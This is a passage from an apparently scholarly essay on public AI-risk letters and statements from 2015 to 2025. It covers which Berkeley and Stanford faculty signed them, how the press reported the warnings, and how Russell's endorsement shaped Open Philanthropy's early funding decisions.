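Most of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern matters such as privacy, legal responsibility, shared prosperity and autonomous weapons. The last five deal with "longer-term issues". Among them is Principle 21, under which AI's risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", require planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact".

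Expected impact means roughly the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Nils Nilsson, for example, told Kruel that the chance of extinction from an unsafe self-modifying AI was 0.01 per cent. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 800,000 lives, before counting future generations. On that reading, even a scientist who thought extinction very unlikely committed to a serious effort by signing. A scientist who put the chance at zero could also sign, because the principle ties effort to risk without specifying how large the risk is, and zero risk would require no effort.

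The institute published comments from some of the researchers who signed, including one assistant professor from each university. Anca Dragan of Berkeley, Russell's co-author on the off-switch paper, chose the principle on value alignment. She said she didn't expect robots to revolt, but they would optimise whatever people told them to, so people had to ask for the world they actually wanted. Stefano Ermon of Stanford chose the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons, and said he didn't want his own work to help anyone start wars or harm people. Dragan's comment is a short version of Russell's argument, whereas Ermon's isn't about machines escaping control. Both signatures count equally towards the total, now 5,720. Russell signed too, so at least three faculty members from the two universities signed the document.

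### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its third text, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and in a way that others could verify. If the labs didn't do this quickly, the letter urged governments to impose a moratorium. It also asked for AI regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

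Signatories to this letter asked particular companies to do something expensive, but the letter was less definite about the danger. It raised the worst possibilities as questions, asking whether people should build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and risk losing control of civilisation. The same paragraph also asked about propaganda and lost jobs. The letter doesn't use the word "extinction", and "existential risk" appears only in the titles of works it cites.

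The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Russell, Yoshua Bengio, other AI experts and the heads of several campaign groups. The other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. Russell therefore had some say over the wording, while nearly all the others could only choose whether to sign.

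By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The institute's sample of the most prominent signatories at that date includes two Berkeley faculty, Russell and the emeritus professor Chi-yuen Wang. It also includes two people who work or have worked at Berkeley but are not faculty, the researcher Andrew Critch and CHAI's executive director, Mark Nitzberg. It includes no Stanford faculty. The organisers had already counted over 1,500 professors among the signatories by the end of March, so more faculty from both universities probably signed than the sample shows.

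Some of the early signatures were false. According to the Future of Life Institute, someone shared the letter on social media before the planned release, and people "incorrectly and maliciously" added others to the list. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was among those falsely listed. He had signed the 2015 letter, but he said publicly that he hadn't signed this one and disagreed with its premise. The institute then tightened its checks and said the names at the top of the list were genuine. Copies of the list made in the first day or two are therefore unreliable.

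*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the labs did not pause their research and that current systems are substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4.

### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was much shorter and blunter. Its signatories agreed that the world should treat reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The center is a nonprofit run by Dan Hendrycks, who had finished his doctorate at Berkeley the year before the statement. Two of the Berkeley signatories, Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, had supervised him.

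This was the first of the four texts to name extinction outright, but it gave no probability, date, mechanism or policy. A signatory could think the chance was one in a thousand, as long as they thought that was enough to justify the kind of attention nuclear war receives. Signatories could also disagree about whether the danger came from machines with the wrong goals or from people who misused them.

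The Center for AI Safety says that it kept the text short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. An opinion is common knowledge when the people who share it know that the others hold it, and know that the others know this too. Two worried computer scientists in the same department may both say nothing because each thinks she is the only one. Both could learn from a public list of names that others share their concern, even if the signatories disagreed about everything except that one sentence.

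The names that the center displayed in October 2024 include eight Berkeley faculty:

- Four full professors: Russell and Song in computer science, Brent Mishler, and Juliana Schroeder, who studies management.
- Two associate professors: Dragan, and the statistician Will Fithian.
- One assistant professor, Steinhardt, who had been the Stanford student on the 2015 list.
- One emeritus professor, the physicist Christopher McKee.

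Stanford has eleven:

- Six full professors: Mehran Sahami, who chaired the computer science department, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the physicists Steven Kivelson and Shamit Kachru, the infectious disease specialist Stephen Luby and the political scientist Margaret Levi.
- One associate professor, Michal Kosinski, in psychology.
- One assistant professor, Diyi Yang.
- Three emeritus professors: Jean-Claude Latombe in computer science, Martin Hellman in electrical engineering and Michael Jacobs in medicine.

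Peter Norvig signed too, but as an education fellow at Stanford, so he isn't in the count. In 2015 he had written that he doubted superior intelligence would bring the powers that I. J. Good imagined. By 2023 he was willing to call reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It isn't clear from the sentence he signed whether he had changed his mind about those powers or thought that even a small risk deserved the effort.

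| Document | Names counted | UC Berkeley | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, 2015 | Prominent signatories | 1 tenured | 1, by his own description |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Faculty named above | At least 2 (1 tenured, 1 assistant) | At least 1 assistant |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Sample of prominent signatories | 2 (1 tenured, 1 emeritus) | None |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Names on display in October 2024 | 8 (6 tenured, 1 assistant, 1 emeritus) | 11 (7 tenured, 1 assistant, 3 emeritus) |

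The last list is several times longer than the lists for the research letter and the pause letter, so the table doesn't show that support rose. The center divides its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Four of Berkeley's eight are in the first group, and three of those four had tenure. Only two of Stanford's eleven are in that group, one an assistant professor and the other retired, so Stanford's larger total doesn't mean that its AI researchers were more worried than Berkeley's. The center put even the head of Stanford's computer science department among the notable figures. A physicist or a doctor may have thought carefully about AI, but their signature is mostly evidence that worry had spread to other departments.

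### Who signed the mild text but not the strong one

Several famous signatories of the 2015 letter are not on the list of people who signed the extinction statement. They include LeCun; Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI; and Tom Dietterich and Tom Mitchell, two presidents of AAAI. They may have disagreed with the statement, had a policy of not signing things, or not read the email asking them to sign.

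Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman chaired the AAAI panel whose 2009 report suggested telling the public how unlikely "radical outcomes" were. In 2023 both signed the one-sentence statement about extinction, and Selman also signed the pause letter. Either they had changed their minds about the odds or they had come to think that an unlikely outcome deserved a public warning.

The two texts from 2023 differ in what they demand as well as in what they say about the danger. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who ran OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all signed the extinction statement. None of the three is in the sample of prominent names on the pause letter. The statement called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority but did not oblige their companies to do anything by a particular date, whereas the pause letter would have halted their next models. Musk signed the 2015 letter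 and the pause letter but not the extinction statement. The signatures therefore can't be explained only by how strong a claim each person would accept.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, and his colleague Dan Weld signed the 2015 letter, as the university reported at the time. When the extinction statement came out, Calo wrote a rebuttal for the science magazine Undark. He respected many of the signatories and thought most were sincere, but he saw no obvious path from the machine learning models of that time to one that could form hostile intentions or evade every effort to contain it.

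Calo also suspected that the warning suited the industry. A company gives up less by talking about a hypothetical future danger than by dealing with the harm its products already do, such as errors, bias, surveillance and heavy energy use. And if people believe that AI could end the world, they will also think it is powerful and that nobody can risk being left behind. He answered the objection that society can worry about both kinds of harm by arguing that money and attention are limited. He wrote that the word "priority" in the statement seemed to imply this.

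Calo's argument about motives is weakest for professors, since most of the academics on the list had no AI product to sell. It also doesn't bear on whether the risk is real, because a company can profit from a true warning. His point about priorities is better because it explains how someone could sign the 2015 letter and reject the 2023 statement without changing their mind. The 2015 letter said that a broad programme of research, including law and economics, was worth doing. The 2023 statement asked for the risk of extinction to be near the top of the world's agenda, and Calo thought this would push out problems he considered more pressing.

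### Names without agreement

Weld signed the Asilomar principles, but his comment on one of them shows how little a signature can mean. The institute had asked him about principle 19, on avoiding strong assumptions about upper limits on AI's future abilities. He replied "I agree!" and said that as a scientist he opposed unjustified assumptions of any kind. "Yet this principle bothers me", he added, because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses, and about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill, than about an AI system suddenly deciding to kill on its own.

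So Weld accepted the literal words but rejected what he took to be their message. His name belonged on the list, but a journalist would have been wrong to count him among the scientists alarmed about superintelligence. Organisers will attract more people like Weld if they phrase a text more broadly.

Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at UC Irvine, told Shani Murray, also at UC Irvine, that he had signed the pause letter on its first day, although he doubted that a real pause was feasible. He also signed the extinction statement. Presumably he saw the pause letter as a way to raise the alarm and did not much expect the labs to comply.

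The organisers didn't deny any of this. When some signatories hedged, the Future of Life Institute replied, "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent – that's OK". It argued that AI was moving too fast for full consensus on every hard question, and said it was glad that so many leading scientists had signed anyway. This is a fair defence of asking people to sign, since politicians and campaigners often join coalitions on these terms. But the number of signatures shouldn't be taken as the number of people who share the organisers' beliefs.

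The one-sentence statement partly avoids the problem, because it is hard to sign a sentence about extinction while disagreeing with most of it, whereas signatories of 23 principles may dislike several of them. But the statement leaves out nearly everything a government would need to know, including how likely extinction is and what to do about it. The institute's method at Asilomar was more informative, because it asked participants about each principle separately. A public letter could similarly let people sign particular claims and give their own probabilities, though it would probably attract fewer names and less attention.

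### Signing a text and co-writing one

In May 2024 the journal Science published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a policy paper by Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors. Five of them were professors at Berkeley: Russell, Song, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Trevor Darrell. None was on the Stanford faculty. The paper warns that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and that unchecked development could lead to humanity's marginalisation or extinction. It proposes that developers should have to show that their most powerful systems are safe, and that governments should be ready to license such systems or halt their development.

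Abbeel and Darrell, two senior AI professors at Berkeley, did not sign the extinction statement, although they co-wrote the paper, which discusses extinction. The list of signatories therefore gives an incomplete picture of opinion at Berkeley. They may have preferred a text that gave reasons and remedies to a single sentence, or perhaps nobody asked them to sign. Steinhardt signed the statement but did not co-write the paper.

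Co-authorship is stronger evidence of what a professor believes than a signature is. The journal Science requires every author to approve the final manuscript, and an author can ask for changes or withdraw. The paper also goes on the author's publication list, and colleagues can hold them to its argument. But one of 25 authors may have written very little and accepted many compromises. A policy paper also doesn't present a theorem or experiment, as Russell's work on the off-switch did, so readers still have to trust the authors' judgement on how likely a disaster is.

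People can mistake signing a letter for writing it. When AAAI's magazine printed the 2015 letter, its citation for *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* listed Russell as the first author, followed by other early signatories. A reader who found the letter in a bibliography would take it for a joint article, although most signatories put their names to a finished text.

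### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. It is a single sentence, like the extinction statement, but it also sets out what governments should do. The ban would last until both conditions are met, whereas the pause letter had asked for six months. By 2026 the institute had counted 134,015 signatures, about twelve times as many as on its 2015 letter.

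Russell signed again, commenting that this wasn't a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its developers thought might cause human extinction. His description is milder than the text, which uses the word "prohibition" and also requires public support, a condition unrelated to engineering. Someone who shared Russell's reading and someone who wanted superintelligence stopped permanently could both have signed in good faith.

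The first condition would also give researchers unusual power. In 2015 signatories asked other scientists to study a subject, whereas under the 2025 text the ban could not end until scientists broadly agreed it was safe to go ahead. The statement doesn't specify how large a majority would count as a consensus, or whether researchers employed by AI companies would have a vote.

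## How journalists reported the warnings

Most people who knew about these letters had heard of them from the news, so a professor's signature could hardly sway them unless journalists mentioned it. The earliest case is the newspaper article that Russell wrote with three physicists in 2014, eight months before the research letter.

### Hawking's name and Russell's

The Independent, a British newspaper, published the article on 1 May. Its authors were Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, and only Russell worked on AI. Notes at the end listed their credentials, including Russell's post at Berkeley and his textbook. But the headline began with "Stephen Hawking:" followed by a quoted question about whether people were taking AI seriously enough, as if he had written the piece alone.

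Other outlets mostly did the same:

- TheBlaze's *Stephen Hawking's Ominous Warning About Robots* (2014) called the other authors "three colleagues" in its opening paragraphs. The original article doesn't mention robots.
- io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'* opened with "the world's most famous physicist" and then named Russell as a computer scientist.
- Danielle Haynes, in *Stephen Hawking says threat of artificial intelligence a real concern*, a report for the news agency UPI, named both Russell and Berkeley, but below the headline.
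- TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* listed Russell among "leading scientists" without saying what he was a scientist of.
- Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* came closest to sharing the credit.

TechRadar also credited Hawking with the comparison to an approaching alien civilisation, which Russell had used in his south London talk six months earlier. Even Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which the article had praised, named only Hawking in its notice about the article.

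Andrew Leonard of the online magazine Salon, whom Electronic Design quoted, wrote that runaway AI was one of the oldest ideas in science fiction and that the notability of this warning "stems entirely from the fact that the warning comes from Hawking". He also thought self-driving cars and Siri owed more to cheap sensors and fast data processing than to any progress towards real machine intelligence.

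Tegmark, a physics professor, influenced the 2014 coverage largely by recruiting Hawking, who was more famous, to co-write the article. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, a shortened reprint of a Washington Post feature from December 2015, reports that Tegmark put the article together and recruited all three of his co-authors. He also persuaded many well-known people to support the Future of Life Institute, and the actor Morgan Freeman joined its governing board. Freeman had starred in *Transcendence*, the film about a superintelligent machine that the article discussed in its opening. Joel Achenbach, who wrote the feature, thought the rise of AI anxiety was "as much a story about media relations as it is about technological change".

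Readers who noticed Russell's name would not have learned his main argument, because the four authors left out the problem of badly specified objectives, which he could explain better than a physicist. They relied instead on I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and on the point that no physical law stops a machine from out-computing a brain. They also complained that hardly anyone outside four nonprofit institutes was doing serious research on the subject. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of one of these, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as the University of Cambridge (2014) pointed out, and Tegmark had just co-founded another. Neither the Independent's notes nor TechRadar's report mentioned these links.

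The Atlantic remarked soon afterwards that few people cared. In December Hawking repeated the warning to the BBC without any co-authors, saying that AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Associated Press' *Hawking* (2014) carried the story worldwide. A blogger predicted in *The Future Threat of AI* (2014) that the names of Hawking and Musk would hold the media's attention for a day or two. The comparison is rough because Hawking's words were also starker in December, but he clearly didn't need an AI professor as a co-author to make news. Snopes found that the New York Post ran a story about his warning in May 2023, five years after his death.

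By featuring Hawking in headlines and leaving out Russell, editors made the warning easier to reject as an outsider's. When Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak voiced similar fears, TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) dismissed him as yet another technology pioneer "with no connection to artificial intelligence", and put Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates in the same group. Nobody could have made that objection to Russell.

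### Killer robots

The research letter of January 2015 didn't mention extinction, but some headlines about it were frightening. Michael Littman (2015), a computer scientist at Brown University, quoted one, "Top Scientists Have an Ominous Warning About Artificial Intelligence", in an essay arguing that a machine takeover would probably never happen. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the letter "remarkably even-handed" and accused BBC News of publishing a falsehood about it. The same author claimed in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI* (2015), a post on the forum Slashdot, that technology reporters were deliberately misreporting the story. Oren Etzioni, who had signed the letter, also complained about coverage of the subject.

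Headline writers wrongly attributed worry about existential risks to everyone who signed the letter. The mistake was partly excusable, because the letter's organisers did have that worry.

Pictures made this worse. Tegmark complained on Edge in 2015 about journalists who illustrated articles on AI with gun-toting robots. In 2019 Russell told Danny Fortson of the Times of London that he only gave interviews to journalists who promised not to illustrate the article with a Terminator. Russell's argument is about a machine that does what its designers specified, but a picture of an armed robot suggests one that hates people. A reader who gets the idea from the picture will reasonably ask why anyone would build such a machine.

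Fortson pointed out that Russell had helped to make *Slaughterbots*, a short film from 2017 in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down students and politicians. Russell's own use of horror made his complaint about journalists who did the same a little weaker, though he could answer that the film is about weapons that people aim at other people, a separate danger from machines escaping control. Fortson also admitted that his own newspaper had recently run a picture of a Terminator with its review of *Human Compatible*.

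### "He wrote the book"

Russell's credentials mattered to journalists when they wrote about him. In 2015, one interviewer introduced him as co-author of "the premier AI textbook", in an introduction that the University of Kentucky reproduces. Fortson found it disconcerting that Russell essentially agreed with the doom-mongers, "because he quite literally wrote the book on the technology". A reviewer for The Next Web conceded that warnings of a robot apocalypse are very easy to dismiss, but cited Russell's expertise as a reason to reconsider. In Times Higher Education, John Gilbey, who teaches computer science at Aberystwyth University, called Russell's book an important text.

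The Next Web's review is the best evidence in this coverage that Russell's standing changed how a journalist treated the idea. The evidence isn't strong, since any reviewer would mention an author's profession. But this reviewer also raised the usual reason for ignoring the subject and cited Russell's knowledge to answer it.

Articles about the danger itself put other people ahead of the Berkeley and Stanford professors. Achenbach opened with Bostrom, "the world's spookiest philosopher". He also interviewed Russell, as the Future of Life Institute (2015) noted, but The Week's shortened version mentions Russell only as one of Tegmark's "illustrious co-authors" and does not quote him. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, published the previous month, profiled Bostrom and named Hawking, Musk and Gates as admirers of his book.

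In the blog post *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Brigitte Nerlich (2023) looked through about 200 British press articles published since 2007 that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". Bostrom, Musk, Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees came up repeatedly, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, joined them in 2023. Nerlich said the post only scratched the surface, and her search terms favoured Rees, who had co-founded a centre with "existential risk" in its name. Still, she mentions Russell only as a co-author of the 2014 article, although her search covered years in which he was giving interviews and promoting a book.

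### The statements of 2023

Company executives were more prominent in coverage by 2023. The Guardian's report on the extinction statement, which Nerlich quotes, mentioned "hundreds of executives and academics" and then singled out the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* named Hinton, Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, but none of the nineteen Berkeley and Stanford faculty who signed.

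The critics whom journalists quoted had changed too. Achenbach had consulted two AI researchers at MIT, Daniela Rus, who said that runaway superintelligence rarely came up in her laboratory, and Boris Katz, who worried about "superstupid" systems to which people give too much power. In 2023 Popular Science quoted the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff and Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit that studies the harms of AI. Rus had objected that the machines weren't good enough, whereas Baker, like Calo, thought that talk of extinction distracted from present harm.

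| Article | First person named for the warning | Description | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechRadar, 2014 | Stephen Hawking | "well-known theoretical physicist" | None |
| Electronic Design, 2014 | Stephen Hawking | None | Leonard, a journalist |
| The Week, from the Washington Post, 2015 | Nick Bostrom | "the world's spookiest philosopher" | Rus and Katz, AI researchers at MIT |
| Fortson, 2019 | Stuart Russell | "renowned British computer scientist" | "Most computer scientists", none by name |
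| Popular Science, 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | "Godfather of AI" | Baker, a research engineer, and Rushkoff, a media theorist |

Five articles can't represent thousands, but they show that journalists did not routinely balance a worried professor with an unworried one. Only Achenbach quoted academic AI researchers who disagreed. By September 2026 the usual source had changed again. Brown (2026), in the Scripps News report *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, attributed the warning to "people in the artificial intelligence industry".

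### What happens when researchers count

Several teams have analysed AI news systematically and found mostly business stories in the years before ChatGPT. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, found that business and technology were the main topics of AI coverage in five major American papers from 2009 to 2018. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* describes a study of eight months of reporting in six British outlets, in which nearly 60 per cent of articles focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives. Rasmus Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, adds that a third of the distinct sources in that study came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

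Coverage of AI grew sharply between about 2014 and 2016, according to earlier studies reviewed in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). Russell's first warnings date from this period, but so do Bostrom's book, Musk's and Hawking's remarks and rapid progress in deep learning, so we can't tell from the timing alone which of these increased coverage.

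Ryazanov and his colleagues collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI that 18 popular English-language news sites published in the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They used software to label the situation that each sentence about AI described, such as somebody giving a warning. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it. Some sites had hardly covered AI before, and only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles came from the first six months.

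The share of articles with at least one danger-related label also rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and warnings became up to three times as common relative to other labels. Two people classified 400 of the danger-related sentences by hand. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. Much of the increase came from worries about fraud and other specific abuses, but vague or very broad threats also roughly doubled.

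Before the release, about 50 of the 132 articles on AI each month contained a danger-related label (37.7 per cent). Afterwards, about 377 of 842 did (44.8 per cent). If the share had stayed at 37.7 per cent, the number would still have risen to about 317, so the growth in AI news accounts for roughly four-fifths of the increase.

So professors probably caused little of the rise, at least directly. The release of a product that anyone could try explains the timing of the jump much better than a warning Russell had been giving for nine years. The extinction statement came out the day before the study period ended, so it can't have contributed much either. The pause letter, GPT-4 and Hinton's departure from Google could have contributed, but Ryazanov and colleagues don't try to separate their effects or claim that any of them caused the change.

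Better evidence on the pause letter comes from Germany. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, covers 905 articles about text-generating AI published in ten German newspapers and magazines from November 2022 to April 2024. Software picked out personal names, and a human coder then recorded who each quoted person was and what kind of expertise they offered. People from business made 30.07 per cent of the 1,247 appearances by people quoted on the subject, and people from science made 29.83 per cent. Musk appeared 33 times and Altman 32.

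So German scientists received plenty of attention. But when the team sorted the quoted experts by expertise, 41 per cent had the skills to build AI systems, and most of these came from companies. Only 20 per cent studied how the systems work, and nearly all of these were scientists. Another 25 per cent spoke about ethics and social consequences, and about half of these were scientists. The coders agreed only moderately well on these categories, and Lüders and colleagues treat the result as tentative.

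In the first months, German journalists mostly quoted people who used ChatGPT or felt its effects. In April 2023, just after the pause letter, people who build AI rose to 35 per cent of those quoted and ethical commentators to 18 per cent, while users and people affected fell to 15 per cent. Lüders and colleagues suggest that the letter made the technology look like something that needed expert assessment. If they are right, a letter that Russell helped to shape changed whom journalists quoted, though the change was brief and mainly favoured people who build AI. The coders didn't record whether a scientist was worried about catastrophe, so the figures don't measure how often professors gave the warning or how often they rejected it.

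Hanna Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found a much stronger tilt towards companies in the New York Times. In articles from January to March 2024, 67 per cent of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. The newspaper called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert" but industry people just "experts", which Barakat took as a sign that journalists now expect expertise to come from companies. She may be right, but reporters also use "outside" to tell readers that a source has no stake in the story, in which case the word favours the professor.

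### Alarmism and company publicity

In 2015 critics accused journalists of inventing alarm that wasn't in the letter. That charge doesn't apply to the extinction statement, which used the word "extinction" itself. This time critics complained that journalists were passing on a frightening message that suited the companies. Baker called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Rushkoff thought the executives were bluffing, "essentially saying 'hold me back!'", although he also told Popular Science that most of the signatories meant well. A writer for dot.LA argued that bias, labour violations and non-consensual pornography deserved more coverage but attracted fewer clicks than armed killer robots.

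Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the statement, replied that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. He added that many people in the field had privately been worried for some time. This answers the charge that the worry was made up for publicity, at least for those people. It doesn't answer the complaint about space, because leading with extinction still pushes other stories down the page.

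Most researchers who have measured the coverage think it did not become alarmist as a whole. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, accepts that there is plenty of sensational writing about killer robots, but says that studies of AI news overall find it generally positive and find that journalists often believe companies too readily. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, which found more critical reporting than the studies Nielsen describes. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading American dailies were mostly cautious and wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors were discussing their own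 tools. That suggests companies usually benefit from journalists through ordinary favourable coverage, and need stories about the end of the world less than Baker's argument implies.

However, the articles people remember may differ from the average. In October 2025, the media critic Howard Kurtz (2025) complained in *Apocalypse Now?*, on the Fox News website, that the press was suddenly "freaking out" about AI. One of his examples was a New York Times column that introduced Yoshua Bengio as a computer science professor and the most-cited researcher alive, and reported that he had trouble sleeping because he feared AI might engineer a lethal pathogen. The columnist also quoted Meta's AI chief, who expected a new era of prosperity, but Kurtz predicted that readers would remember "the guy who can't sleep".

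## How funders responded, and whether their money compromised the endorsement

Russell's name counted for more with Holden Karnofsky than with editors, who often left it out of their headlines. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and later led Open Philanthropy, the foundation that grew out of it. Most of the foundation's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In September 2016, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* described the founding grant to Russell's centre, CHAI, as Open Philanthropy's biggest in the field so far.

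### The missing experts

Karnofsky first heard the argument about AI catastrophe in 2007. His most important question was why so few people with relevant expertise seemed concerned, he recalls in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016). He assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state.

He published a longer account at the same time, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which includes his best guess at the missing counterargument. An AI system can be a tool, like a route planner that suggests a road and leaves the driving to a person, or an agent that acts by itself. If advanced AI came mostly as tools, MIRI's fears about machines pursuing the wrong goals would largely no longer apply.

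His view began to shift when he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues mostly weren't interested in MIRI's questions, or were afraid of looking unserious, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss them. In early 2014 GiveWell began asking senior academics directly.

GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) gives an insider's explanation of the silence. Russell said that some colleagues still didn't consider long-term risk a serious topic, some saw discussion of it as an attack on their field, and most were busy with more immediate problems. He thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework for studying the risk, and suggested that about a dozen researchers spend a week or two working on one. He considered funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF) or DARPA,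 the Pentagon's research agency, unlikely until that framework existed.

Russell also drew a distinction much like Karnofsky's, between agents and machines that only prove theorems. But he didn't find it very comforting, since people could still do dangerous things with a superintelligent theorem-prover's output. Another professor, Tom Dietterich, gave a less stark picture of the field. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) reports him as saying that the AI community was concerned about the societal risks of advanced AI.

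Before *Superintelligence* came out, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, because its message was so close to what MIRI had been saying without much success. But Russell, whom he considered a mainstream figure in the field, accepted that value alignment was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he didn't see any AI researchers relying on the distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field told him many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

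Karnofsky, a major funder, named Russell's endorsement as one reason he changed his mind. Another was the excitement about deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. This had persuaded him that agents might be easier to build than tools. He had also come to think better of MIRI as an organisation. His account is evidence that Russell influenced him, but it doesn't show by how much.

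### What Karnofsky took from Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and the research letter followed. Open Philanthropy had paused its own investigation until the conference. It sent Howie Lempel, who worked on catastrophic risks, and its adviser Jacob Steinhardt, the Stanford doctoral student who had joined the conversation with Russell. In March Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". Its staff thought the letter made it fairly clear that a wide variety of people with relevant expertise saw real risks and useful research to do.

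Karnofsky knew that the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of *Superintelligence*. But he concluded from it, and from reports of the conference, that his theory about strong, unstated counterarguments had been wrong.

Karnofsky did more than defer to professors. He concluded that no academic field, including computer science, was "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. Professors had mattered to him mainly because they were the people most likely to know a good reason not to worry.

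Here is an example, with invented numbers, of why finding out that they had no such reason could change his mind. Suppose somebody starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a risk is serious. If experts had studied it, they might stay silent 10 per cent of the time when it was serious and 90 per cent of the time when it wasn't. Their silence would then lower the probability to 10 per cent. But if they had never studied it, they would be silent either way, and the probability should stay at 50 per cent. So a person who took their silence as evidence, and then learns that they never studied the risk, should go from 10 back to 50 per cent, even if no expert has said that the risk is real.

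Open Philanthropy applied similar reasoning, less convincingly, to the people who signed the letter. Its August 2015 report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considers two possibilities. If the signatories meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they didn't, their signatures suggested that people well placed to examine the problem weren't doing so, which was also a reason to err on the side of concern.

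This leaves out signatories who had thought about superintelligence, doubted that it would be so dangerous, and signed because the text was mild. Norvig signed the letter and published his doubts about the intelligence explosion in the same year. Finding that experts hadn't engaged with the question means only that their silence is no longer reassuring. In the example, that finding can't raise the probability above 50 per cent, so the rest of the case has to come from the arguments.

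The signs of expert support were also less independent than they looked, because some of the apparent change in the field's views came from one professor, Russell. He explained his colleagues' silence to GiveWell and suggested it talk to Horvitz and Selman, both of whom later signed the letter. He also agreed on Edge with part of Bostrom's case, helped write the research priorities attached to the letter, and signed it himself.

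Karnofsky's 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that Open Philanthropy staff had requested 35 conversations with AI researchers they didn't know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and had held 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and most of the researchers hadn't spent much time on the question. But a few prominent people whom staff thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk, so the conversations probably understate the opposition.

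Karnofsky also decided that, when judging future unusual ideas, he would treat a lack of expert endorsements as weaker evidence against them and give more weight to arguments that were getting attention among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. But effective altruists had been among the main promoters of the worry about AI, so their attention was not much of an independent check on it. Karnofsky acknowledged the risk that he and his advisers were in an "echo chamber", though he didn't think it fatal.

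### The first grants to mainstream academics

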